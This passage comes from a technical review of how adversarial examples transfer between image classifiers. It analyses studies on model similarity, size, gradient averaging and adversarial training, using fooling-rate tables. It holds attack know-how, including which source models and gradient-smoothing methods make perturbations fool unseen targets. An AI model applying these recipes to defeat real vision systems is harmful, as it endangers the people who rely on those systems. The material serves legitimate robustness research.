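| 500 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 2,500 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.77 |

With ten times as many images, sampling error alone should fall by a factor of about 3.2, from 1.88 to 0.59. The measured 0.77 is slightly higher, but an estimate from ten sets is too rough to tell whether the difference is meaningful. For a pair with a fooling rate near 15%, an error of 0.77 points changes the SAT score by about 0.05. The average for ResNet-50 recipes is 0.54 higher than the average for architectures, a gap far too large to result from the choice of images.

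### Similarity and the value of combining models

If SAT captures real differences between networks, two dissimilar models should make a better team, because one can correct the other's mistakes. Hwang and colleagues tested this by averaging the raw output scores of each pair and measuring how far the combined error fell below the average error of the two models:

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error of the ensemble}}{\text{average error of its members}}$$

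Across the 2,346 pairs, similarity and error reduction had a correlation of −0.32. More similar pairs had smaller error reductions, as expected, but similarity accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Hwang and colleagues call the correlation strong, and its p-value is tiny, partly because there are so many pairs. However, the pairs are not independent, since every model appears in 68 of them.

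The clusters make a modest practical difference. The table gives the average error reduction for ensembles of two and five models.

| How the models were chosen | Two models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| All from one cluster | 7.13% | 12.58% |
| Each from a different cluster | 7.84% | 14.11% |
| At random | 7.78% | 14.01% |

Choosing every model from one cluster is clearly worse than choosing at random, but choosing from different clusters is barely better. This is expected, since a random pair comes from different clusters about 90% of the time. The test confirms that models within a cluster tend to share errors on ordinary images as well as under attack. It gives little reason to think that ten is the best number of clusters.

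A distillation experiment produced less certain results. Hwang and colleagues trained 25 small ViTs, each with a different teacher, and compared each student's accuracy with its teacher's similarity to DeiT-S, a larger version of the student. Transformer teachers more similar to DeiT-S tended to have more accurate students (a correlation of 0.70), while the opposite held for the other teachers (−0.51). Judging from the p-values of 0.078 and 0.030, there were only about seven transformer teachers and 18 others, so the apparent reversal needs a larger test.

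### How much the two directions differ

A two-way score is convenient for clustering, but it doesn't show which direction transfers better, which would matter a great deal to an attacker choosing a source model. In the matrix of Mahmood and colleagues, examples made on the 224-pixel ViT-L fooled ResNet-50 on 43.7% of images, while those made on ResNet-50 fooled the ViT-L on 18.8%. The average is 31%, the same as for a pair that transfers at 31% in both directions.

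Hwang and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how common such differences are. To save computation when adding a new model, they suggest making adversarial examples only on that model and testing them on the others. Across their collection, this one-way score correlated at 0.82 with the two-way score.

This allows a rough estimate of how closely the two directions agree. If the scores for the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between one direction and their average is

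$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Setting this equal to 0.82 gives ρ ≈ 0.34. The estimate is approximate because SAT averages the rates before taking the logarithm, but it suggests that transfer from A to B only weakly predicts transfer from B to A. The models have similar clean accuracy, so much of the asymmetry must come from something other than accuracy differences.

The one-way score was still accurate enough for Hwang and colleagues to place two new models, a ResNeXt-50 trained differently from the one in their collection and a DeiT-S trained by distillation. Despite the change in training, each joined the cluster that already contained its architecture, though two models are a small test.

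## Experiments that vary a model's size or accuracy

The similarity scores of Hwang and colleagues cannot show whether larger or more accurate networks make better sources or harder targets. Lei Wu and colleagues had already tested how a source's architecture, size and test accuracy affect the success of its adversarial examples on other models in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their tables also contain evidence, which they did not discuss, about the effect of a target's size.

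### Two sizes from each of three families

For the architecture test, Wu and colleagues attacked two ResNets, two VGGs and two DenseNets, using 5,000 ImageNet images that all six networks label correctly. They compared FGSM with I-FGSM, which took five steps of 5/255, under a perturbation budget of 15/255. I-FGSM transferred better in 22 of the 30 source-target pairs, contrary to what Kurakin and colleagues had found. The eight exceptions were all attacks from a VGG on a ResNet or a DenseNet.

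The two networks in each family differ mainly in size, so comparing them removes much of the effect of architecture. The table gives average fooling rates over the four networks outside the family, which excludes the high rates between networks in the same family.

| Network | As source, FGSM | As source, I-FGSM | As target, FGSM | As target, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 42.0% | 48.7% | 41.4% | 43.3% |
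| ResNet-101 | 33.5% | 42.9% | 24.7% | 31.8% |
| VGG-13 | 20.8% | 16.3% | 46.7% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 21.9% | 16.8% | 40.1% | 51.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.1% | 57.8% | 28.6% | 32.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 42.4% | 55.7% | 22.1% | 26.0% |

The larger network is the harder target in all three families and under both attacks. Clean errors cannot explain this, because every network labels all 5,000 clean images correctly. But the larger network in each pair is also more accurate, so either size or accuracy could be the cause.

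The evidence about sources is weaker. ResNet-18 is a clearly better source than ResNet-101, but the two DenseNets differ by at most two percentage points, and the larger VGG is slightly better than the smaller one. The ResNet result also depends on the target, since I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-101 fooled DenseNet-161 more often than those made on ResNet-18 (43.2% against 35.8%).

Wu and colleagues made a second matrix using 100 small steps per image, and it shows the same pattern. ResNet-152 was a harder target than ResNet-34, and VGG-19 was a harder target than VGG-13. ResNet-34 was a better source than ResNet-152, but VGG-19 was a better source than VGG-13.

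The VGGs are by far the worst sources here, although they were the best in Su and colleagues' matrix. Su and colleagues used a main budget five times as large. Wu and colleagues' VGGs also have batch normalisation, which the original design lacks. Neither study tested whether these differences matter.

### Deeper sources on ImageNet and smaller datasets

Wu and colleagues based their conclusion about size on a different experiment. They attacked a VGG-19 with examples from many public models outside the VGG family and plotted each source's test error against its number of parameters. The strongest sources had low error and few parameters. The researchers report the same result for other targets.

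They explain the effect of accuracy by proposing that all accurate models approximate the true boundaries between categories, so their boundaries resemble each other. An inaccurate model has different boundaries, and its examples exploit weaknesses that the others lack. One of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, fits this explanation. LeNet, a simple early convolutional network, had a test accuracy of only 76.9%. Its I-FGSM examples fooled a ResNet-20 and a DenseNet about 31% of the time, while the examples made on those two networks fooled the other one 86% and 93% of the time.

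LeNet was also the hardest target, with fooling rates of 25% and 26%, so an inaccurate network is not always easy to fool. If those rates were computed over all test images, they barely exceed LeNet's clean error of 23.1%.

The ImageNet plot is weaker evidence that adversarial examples from larger models transfer less well, because parameter count also differs between model families. DenseNets have few parameters and low error, and they are the best sources in the table above. Their design could explain this as well as their small size could.

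A cleaner test used the handwritten digits of MNIST. Wu and colleagues trained fully connected networks that differed only in their number of hidden layers, each 500 units wide, and attacked them with FGSM at 40/255. A least-squares fit to their twelve fooling rates, which average 47.1%, gives these effects in percentage points:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Source effect | Target effect |
|---|---|---|---|
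| 0 | 8,000 | +17.1 | +2.4 |
| 2 | 650,000 | +2.7 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 million | −2.5 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 2.2 million | −17.3 | 0.0 |

Depth changes the source effect by 34 points and the target effect by less than four. This is almost the reverse of the ImageNet results, where size had its most consistent effect on targets.

The attack may exaggerate the trend among sources, because FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate for a network without hidden layers than for a deep one. An iterated attack would show whether the deeper networks were still poor sources. Accuracy probably does not explain the trend. Wu and colleagues report test accuracies above 98% for all four networks. A classifier without hidden layers usually reaches only about 92% on MNIST, but if that were the case here, the best source would be the least accurate network.

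On CIFAR-10, FGSM examples from ResNet-20, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 fooled a DenseNet on 71.6%, 65.8% and 40.3% of images. ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 differ in accuracy by only 0.1 points, so accuracy cannot explain the drop between them. But examples from ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than examples from ResNet-44 did. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that, against commercial services, sources of intermediate depth could outperform both simpler and deeper ones.

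### Gradient noise

Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer badly when the source's loss surface is rough. The gradient then changes sharply between nearly identical images, and much of its direction reflects local detail that other networks do not share. Averaging the gradient *g* over many slightly noisy copies of the image should cancel this detail:

$$G_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[g(x+\xi)\big]$$

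Here ξ is random noise with standard deviation σ, and *G* is the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. A simple calculation shows how much averaging could help. Suppose that *g* = *G* + *h*, where the noise *h* is perpendicular both to *G* and to the target's gradient *g<sub>t</sub>*. Then

$$\cos(g,g_t)=\frac{\cos(G,g_t)}{\sqrt{1+\lVert h\rVert^2/\lVert G\rVert^2}}$$

If the noise *h* is three times as long as *G*, a single gradient has only 32% of *G*'s alignment with the target. Averaging 20 independent samples divides the squared length of the noise by 20 and raises the figure to 83%.

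Wu and colleagues found that this alignment rose steadily with the number of samples, measuring it on 5,000 images for two pairs of networks. They also split the gradient of a ResNet-34 on one image into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small change in either direction fooled the ResNet-34. A small change in the averaged direction also fooled a DenseNet-121, but a large change in the direction of the remainder did not.

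They then added the averaging to I-FGSM, with 20 samples per step. With the budget, number of steps and step size unchanged, the fooling rate rose from 58.7% to 82.2% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, and from 15.9% to 49.2% in the opposite direction. They drew the images separately for the two experiments, but that could not explain gains this large. Wang and He's variance tuning later used gradients from nearby images in a similar way.

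Wu and colleagues did not measure whether deeper networks have noisier gradients, and they write that they do not fully understand why deeper sources transfer worse. Their second matrix allows a partial check because it includes results for I-FGSM with and without averaging, both with 100 gradients per image. The table shows average rates between each ResNet and three other networks: DenseNet-121, VGG-13 and VGG-19.

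| Role and attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, ordinary gradients | 51.5% | 47.7% |
| Source, averaged gradients | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| Target, ordinary gradients | 37.5% | 27.0% |
| Target, averaged gradients | 67.3% | 51.9% |

Averaging almost eliminates the smaller network's advantage as a source, as one would expect if noise caused that advantage, but the larger network is still the harder target. This suggests that size affects sources and targets for different reasons, although the comparison covers only one pair of sizes and the averaged attack also took fewer, larger steps.

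### Three sizes of ViT

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for an effect of model size among transformers. Their ten models included three ViTs with 16-pixel patches, which they describe as pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Model | Attention blocks | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 8 | 49 million | 77.9% |
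| ViT-B | 12 | 87 million | 81.8% |
| ViT-L | 24 | 304 million | 83.1% |

Both heatmaps use 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten models label correctly. One heatmap is for FGSM and the other is for Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that bring the source model closer to an error.

From the FGSM heatmap, Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that transfer within a family falls as the models grow, but they explain this in two different ways. In their introduction, they describe weaker transfer between large and small versions in both directions, which would be a pair effect caused by the difference in size. Their conclusion is that more attention blocks make a model more robust to transferred attacks, which is a target effect. Three ViTs give only six ordered pairs, too few to separate these explanations with much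 confidence.

In other studies, adversarial examples made on smaller ViTs sometimes fool larger ones. In the matrix of Mahmood and colleagues, examples made on ViT-B fooled the 224-pixel ViT-L about 90% of the time at roughly 16/255, and the rate was similar in the other direction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports good transfer among ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, using FGSM. Transfer could still decline with size in these studies, but from a high level.

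White-box robustness did not follow the same trend, although Tang and colleagues found that it usually rises with model size. Among three ViT models, Aldahdooh and colleagues found that ViT-S was the most robust to PGD at a perturbation size of 1/255 and ViT-L was the most robust to FGSM.

### One architecture trained in many ways

Another approach is to keep the source's size fixed and change how it is trained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. They varied data augmentation, adversarial training and several penalties that discourage large gradients, usually at five or more strengths. They then related four properties of each source to its fooling rate under PGD:

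- **Clean accuracy.**
- **White-box fooling rate**, the share of adversarial examples that fool the source itself.
- **Smoothness**, based on the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to the image. A smaller eigenvalue means that the gradient changes more slowly as the image changes.
- **Gradient similarity**, the cosine of the angle between the source's and the target's gradients on the same clean image.

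Smoothness is a property of the source model alone, so it can contribute to a source effect. Gradient similarity depends on both models and is the same whichever one is the source.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for four targets and three budgets on each dataset. The table gives the ranges. A positive correlation for smoothness means that smoother sources transferred better.

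| Property of the source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| White-box fooling rate | −0.03 to 0.20 | −0.16 to 0.15 |
| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

They also fitted linear regressions, in which smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in fooling rates. Adding accuracy and the white-box fooling rate raised that share by at most five percentage points, and by about two on average.

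For attacks on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121 at 16/255, gradient similarity alone explains 34% of the variation and smoothness alone explains 49%. Together, these two main predictors explain 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues do not report a separate coefficient or significance test for each predictor, so the evidence that accuracy adds little is that including it only slightly changes the total variation explained.

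The balance between the two predictors depends on the budget. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 target, raising ε from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation for gradient similarity from 0.91 to 0.76 and raised the one for smoothness from 0.54 to 0.75. A first-order expansion of the gradient helps explain why:

$$\nabla J(x+\delta)\approx\nabla J(x)+H\delta$$

Here δ is the change to the image and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. When δ is small, the gradient stays close to its value at the clean image, where similarity is measured. When δ is larger, *H*δ can change the gradient's direction, and a smooth source model limits this change.

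The correlation with accuracy is weak partly because Zhang and colleagues tried to keep their source models reasonably accurate. It shows that transfer can vary greatly among accurate sources, which is consistent with the finding that a very inaccurate network such as LeNet makes a poor source. The table gives results against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training of the ResNet-18 source | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate on the target |
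|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 93.0% |
| Strong CutMix | 95.9% | 22.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 95.2% | 99.6% |

CutMix is a data augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that augmentation hurts transfer because the source model learns from different data than the target does, which makes their gradients less similar. SAM, which looks for weights around which the training loss stays low, improved both smoothness and gradient similarity.

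Smoothness and gradient similarity may explain why light adversarial training makes a model a better source, while heavy adversarial training can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues found that as adversarial training gets stronger, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, but gradient similarity keeps falling.

They also tested ViTs on the full set of ImageNet categories, using PGD at 16/255 and six convolutional targets, some of them adversarially trained. Adversarial examples made on a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches fooled the targets on 38.9% of images on average when the ViT-B had standard training, and on 60.6% when it was trained with SAM. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%) but was the better source against every target. Architecture and size cannot explain the difference, because they were the same in both versions. The comparison does not isolate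 the effect of SAM, however, because the standard version also had pre-training on a larger dataset and strong augmentation.

Stopping training early is another way to change a model's accuracy without changing its size. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that partly trained networks make better sources than fully trained ones. The strongest source in its experiments was a ResNet-18, which fits the results of Wu and colleagues.

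### Why size and accuracy are hard to separate

Developers usually release a larger version of a network because it is more accurate. They may increase the parameter count by adding layers, widening existing ones or both. In some families, such as the EfficientNets, larger models also take larger images. Large models may also need more pre-training or stronger augmentation, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that such choices can change transfer even when size stays the same.

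Comparing public models can therefore show that larger ones behave differently, but not why. Each of the experiments above controls some of these factors.

| Experiment | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, pairs within ImageNet families | Depth, parameters and accuracy, sometimes width | Family, input size, test images |
| Wu and colleagues, MNIST | Depth and parameters | Layer width, input size |
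| Aldahdooh and colleagues, three ViTs | Depth, width, parameters and accuracy | Patch size, pre-training dataset |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNets | Training recipe and accuracy | Architecture, size, input size |
| Zhang and colleagues, ViT-B | Training recipe, pre-training and accuracy | Architecture, size |

Regression cannot separate the effects of size and accuracy in the smallest comparisons. A regression on both has three coefficients, including the intercept, so it would fit three ViTs perfectly whatever the real cause. Stopping the larger networks early to equalise accuracy would only partly solve this, because early stopping itself changes how well a source model's adversarial examples transfer. A better experiment would train models of several sizes with each of several recipes and estimate the source and target effects separately.

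### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The older findings about size remain largely untested on current ImageNet models. Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment that varies size within a family such as ConvNeXt or Swin while keeping the training recipe fixed. The claim that large networks make poor sources does not hold across families, since the ConvNeXts were the best sources in ARES-Bench despite having far more parameters than DenseNet-121. ARES-Bench also used variance tuning, which should reduce the disadvantage of large sources if gradient noise weakens them.

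Most recent benchmarks are not designed to test how a model's size or accuracy affects transfer. The main comparisons in *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* include one model from each architecture family, as does the set of ordinary classifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Awad and colleagues used only small source models, so their results cannot show the effect of source size. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measures how success grows with the number of source models in an ensemble, rather than with their size. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which includes models that combine images and text, lists the effect of scale as future work.

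*Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* (2025) is the most direct recent test of depth. It used networks that learn the functions along their connections as well as how to combine them. The study varied the source's depth from one to five layers and averaged the results over eight targets. Transfer generally fell as depth increased, but single-layer sources transferred very poorly, probably because they were too simple to fit the data. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' proposal that a good source is accurate but not unnecessarily large. The results don't settle how depth affects transfer between ImageNet classifiers, because those are too different from Kolmogorov-Arnold networks.

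*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) provides newer evidence about smoothness from an experiment on two ResNets from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The researchers varied the strength of each source model's bias towards simple functions, then tested its CIFAR-10 adversarial examples on the other ResNet at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Examples from the sources with the strongest simplicity bias transferred best, though one intermediate setting did not fit the trend.

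White-box robustness seems to be a poor guide to source quality. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and took one source from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. With only ten sources, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

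## The same architectures with and without adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues found that light adversarial training made a network a better source, while heavy training could make it a worse one. They tested only a few source architectures. Awad and colleagues had 36 architectures, each with and without adversarial training. Their partial matrix of eight sources and 16 targets uses 2,000 validation images (two per category) and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

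The sources are both versions of DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, which have between 3.5 and 8.1 million parameters. The targets are both versions of eight other architectures, most of them far larger.

Ordinary adversarial training is slow because it takes several gradient steps to find a damaging perturbation of the images before each update of the weights. Awad and colleagues used a faster method, free adversarial training, which trains on each batch of images four times in a row and uses each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. The perturbation budget in training was 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the transfer test.

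### Momentum integrated gradients

The attack comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*. It replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. The method starts from a baseline image *b*, usually all black, and moves in a straight line to the real image *x*. It averages the gradient at *s* points along the way and multiplies the result by the distance each pixel has travelled:

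$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\times\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\big(b+\tfrac{k}{s}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The rest of the attack works like MI-FGSM, but uses these values instead of the ordinary gradient. Adding each step to the image is correct if *f* is the loss, but Ma and colleagues define *f* as a probability. If it is the probability of the correct label, the step has to be subtracted. They used *s* = 20, μ = 1 and 25 iterations, or 500 gradients per image.

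With a black baseline, the 20 points are copies of the image at 5%, 10% and so on up to full brightness. The factor *x<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>* is never negative, so it cannot change the sign of a pixel's averaged gradient, and it hardly varies between iterations. In practice the attack therefore follows the average gradient over these copies, much as variance tuning uses gradients from nearby images.

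Ma and colleagues instead attribute its success to implementation invariance, which means that integrated gradients depend only on the function a network computes and not on how the network is built. But ordinary gradients with respect to the image have the same property, so it cannot explain why integrated gradients transfer better. Averaging seems a more likely cause.

The gain is large in their own tests. With Inception-v4 as the source and ViT-L as the target, the full attack succeeded on 50.3% of images, compared with 16.8% for the same iterated attack with ordinary gradients. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* reports a smaller advantage with ResNet-34 as the source. There, integrated gradients raised the momentum attack's success rate from 36.8% to 52.2% on Inception-v3 but only from 17.4% to 21.8% on ViT-S, and variance tuning did better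 on six of the seven targets.

### Robust sources against standard and robust targets

The table gives the mean post-attack accuracies that Awad and colleagues report, each averaged over 32 pairs. Lower numbers mean stronger transfer. The last column, calculated from their full table, shows each mean divided by the targets' mean clean accuracy, which is 78.3% for the standard versions and 64.3% for the robust ones.

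| Sources → targets | Post-attack accuracy | Share of clean accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | 13.16% | 20% |
| Robust → standard | 26.58% | 34% |
| Standard → standard | 32.88% | 42% |
| Standard → robust | 48.09% | 75% |

Adversarial training protects a target well against examples from standard sources but poorly against those from robust ones. In the additive model, robust sources lower accuracy by about 10 points more than the average source across both kinds of target. Accuracy falls by a further 7 points when source and target are both robust or both standard. Robust targets keep 30.6% accuracy on average and standard ones 29.7%, but these averages are close because half the sources are robust. With only standard sources, the robust targets would look much safer.

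Surprisingly, robust sources also did better against standard targets, by 6.3 points on average. Adversarial training improved all four architectures as sources, MobileNetV2 most of all (by 11.9 points), and the robust version did better in 27 of the 32 pairs. The benefit was greatest for attacks from convolutional networks on ViT-B/16, averaging 17.7 points, compared with 5.1 points for attacks on the seven convolutional targets.

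Adversarial training may not explain all of those 6.3 points. The standard versions are public TensorFlow weights, while Awad and colleagues trained the robust versions themselves and used no augmentation for the convolutional ones. Zhang and colleagues found that strong augmentation can make a source much worse. If some of the public weights were trained with more augmentation, that alone could give the robust versions an advantage. Augmentation is a much less plausible explanation for the 35-point gap between robust and standard sources on robust targets.

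Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to the image features the networks use. In integrated-gradient maps for a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 responds to the head, body and legs, while the standard one responds more to feathers and background. Attacks on features that many networks share should transfer well. The maps illustrate this idea but do not test it, since the paper does not measure whether adversarial examples transfer more often between models with more similar maps.

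### Family effects in the standard-to-standard table

Awad and colleagues publish every cell, so the additive model can be fitted to the standard versions. The table below gives post-attack accuracies in percent, with targets in rows. The effects are calculated from the paper's table, and positive effects mean stronger transfer, as in the earlier tables.

| Target ↓ / Source → | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-Tiny | Target effect |
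|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 8.45 | 15.05 | 27.00 | 34.25 | +11.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 17.30 | 16.35 | 28.85 | 34.60 | +8.6 |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 30.65 | 23.75 | 43.80 | 43.55 | −2.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 26.00 | 14.35 | 37.70 | 41.80 | +2.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 46.85 | 39.45 | 60.35 | 59.40 | −18.6 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 18.60 | 5.35 | 21.30 | 26.25 | +15.0 |
| NASNet-Large | 27.15 | 24.20 | 40.85 | 47.85 | −2.1 |
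| ViT-B/16 | 53.05 | 43.85 | 60.35 | 33.90 | −14.9 |
| Source effect | +4.4 | +10.1 | −7.1 | −7.3 | mean accuracy 32.9 |

The predicted accuracy for a cell is the mean accuracy minus both effects. For ViT-Tiny attacking ViT-B/16, this gives 32.9 + 7.3 + 14.9 = 55.1%. The actual accuracy is 33.9%, so the family effect is 21 points. For DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201, the predicted accuracy is 16.8% and the actual accuracy is 8.45%, so the family effect is 8 points. With 2,000 images, the standard error of a cell is at most about 1.1 points, so neither effect is likely to be sampling noise.

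These figures probably understate the family effects. A strong pair effect also lowers the row and column averages used for the prediction, and with only four sources in the table, it lowers them noticeably. Leaving the ViT cell out of the fit raises the prediction to 66.2% and the effect to 32 points. Doing the same for DenseNet raises its effect from 8 to 13 points.

ViT-Tiny is the only transformer among the sources and ViT-B/16 the only one among the targets, so the larger effect could apply to transformers in general rather than only to ViTs. Testing a Swin or XCiT target would help distinguish these explanations. The DenseNet effect is better evidence for a bonus specific to one architecture family, because DenseNet can be compared with the other two convolutional sources.

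Fitting the same model to the other three parts of the table shows how the family effects depend on training. Each entry is the extra points of accuracy that the target loses, and each fit includes all cells.

| Pair | Standard → standard | Robust → robust | Standard → robust | Robust → standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny → ViT-B/16 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-201 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
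| EfficientNet-B0 → EfficientNet-B7 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

A shared architecture helps transfer much more when the two networks also had the same kind of training. In the mixed columns, the DenseNet and EfficientNet effects almost vanish. The robust-to-robust effects for these two families might be larger if accuracy had more room to fall, but the model already predicts accuracies of only about 10%. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that retraining ResNet-50 with different recipes sharply reduced transfer between the copies.

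This also explains three of the five exceptions to the advantage of robust sources, which are the same-family pairs in the table. Attacks from the standard ViT-Tiny, for example, cut the accuracy of the standard ViT-B/16 to 33.9%, while attacks from the robust ViT-Tiny cut it only to 39.5%. An attacker who knows the target's family and that the target had standard training would do better with a standard source from that family. The other two exceptions are attacks from DenseNet-121 on EfficientNet-B7 and from EfficientNet-B0 on MobileNetV3-Large, where the differences are small.

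### Were the accurate targets harder to fool?

The standard targets' clean accuracy ranges from 72.8% to 84.35%, which is wide enough to look for a trend. The figures and correlations that follow are again calculations from the paper's tables.

| Standard target | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Retained under attack from DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 73.05% | 25% |
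| DenseNet-201 | 20.2 | 74.80% | 11% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.4 | 72.80% | 24% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 76.20% | 34% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 83.80% | 63% |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 86.8 | 80.60% | 38% |
| NASNet-Large | 88.9 | 80.60% | 34% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 84.35% | 56% |

For attacks from DenseNet-121, the correlation between the targets' clean accuracy and post-attack accuracy is about 0.89. More accurate targets start with more correct answers, so post-attack accuracy can be divided by clean accuracy to adjust for this. The correlation between clean accuracy and this ratio is still about 0.87, which means the more accurate targets in this table tended to lose a smaller share of their correct answers.

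The share retained also has a correlation of about 0.76 with parameter count. Clean accuracy and parameter count are correlated at 0.85 across the eight targets, so it is hard to say which matters. The comparison is also unstable, since changing the source or leaving out ViT-B/16 alters the result.

| Source | Targets | Correlation with clean accuracy | Correlation with parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
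| DenseNet-121 | All eight | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | Seven convolutional | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ViT-Tiny | All eight | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| ViT-Tiny | Seven convolutional | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Accuracy seems to matter more than size in the first row and less than size in the third. Most of this change comes from ViT-B/16, which is accurate and large, and resists convolutional sources but not ViT-Tiny. Architecture family also matters among three targets with almost the same number of parameters. Under attack from DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 retains 63% of its accuracy, while ResNet-RS-152 and NASNet-Large retain 38% and 34%.

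The seven convolutional targets are the more useful comparison because none of them belongs to the same family as ViT-Tiny. Among them, the trend is strong for both predictors, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of two predictors that rise together. The trend agrees with the within-family pairs of Wu and colleagues, where the larger and more accurate network was always the harder target.

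Another possible cause is that all four sources are small, so larger targets also differ more from their sources in size. The large networks may resist transfer from any source, or only from much smaller networks. Using EfficientNet-B7 or ViT-B/16 as a source would help distinguish these possibilities, and both are already among the 36 architectures.

### How robust should a source be?

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied the strength of adversarial training while keeping the source architecture fixed. They used ten ResNet-50s, one with standard training and nine with adversarial training at budgets from 0.01 to 5. These budgets limit the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) rather than the change to each pixel.

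Springer and colleagues focused on targeted attacks, which Liu and colleagues had found almost never transfer from a single source. They took 1,000 images from different categories, gave each a random wrong label as its target and ran 300 iterations at 16/255. The attack used momentum, a blurred gradient, and random resizing, cropping and flipping. The table gives matching rates for their most successful loss function, which raises the raw score of the target label.

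| Target | Standard source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50-v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNet-Large | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

On convolutional targets, the matching rate peaked near a training budget of 0.1 and then fell. On the two transformers, a more robust source worked better. No single budget is best, even for one kind of target. With the more common cross-entropy loss, a budget of 1 beat 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional targets for which Springer and colleagues give figures.

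The pattern was similar when any wrong label counted as a success, but this was not a separate test of untargeted attacks because it used the same targeted examples. Against targets with strong adversarial training, examples from the standard source hardly transferred, and success rose with the robustness of the source.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues compared the networks' internal features. They altered one image until the source's second-to-last layer responded almost as it did to a different image, then checked whether the target also responded similarly to the two images. Across 9,900 image pairs, the cosine similarity between the ViT's two responses was 0.066 for the standard source, 0.206 for the source with a training budget of 0.5 and 0.086 for the one with a budget of 5. They suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that many standard networks share, while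 a very robust one ignores some of the fragile features that standard networks still use. The measurements support the first part more directly than the second.

### Strongly robust sources against standard targets

Two studies of models with stronger adversarial training contradict Awad and colleagues on one point. Most of the robust models in these two studies come from RobustBench, a public collection and leaderboard of defended networks.

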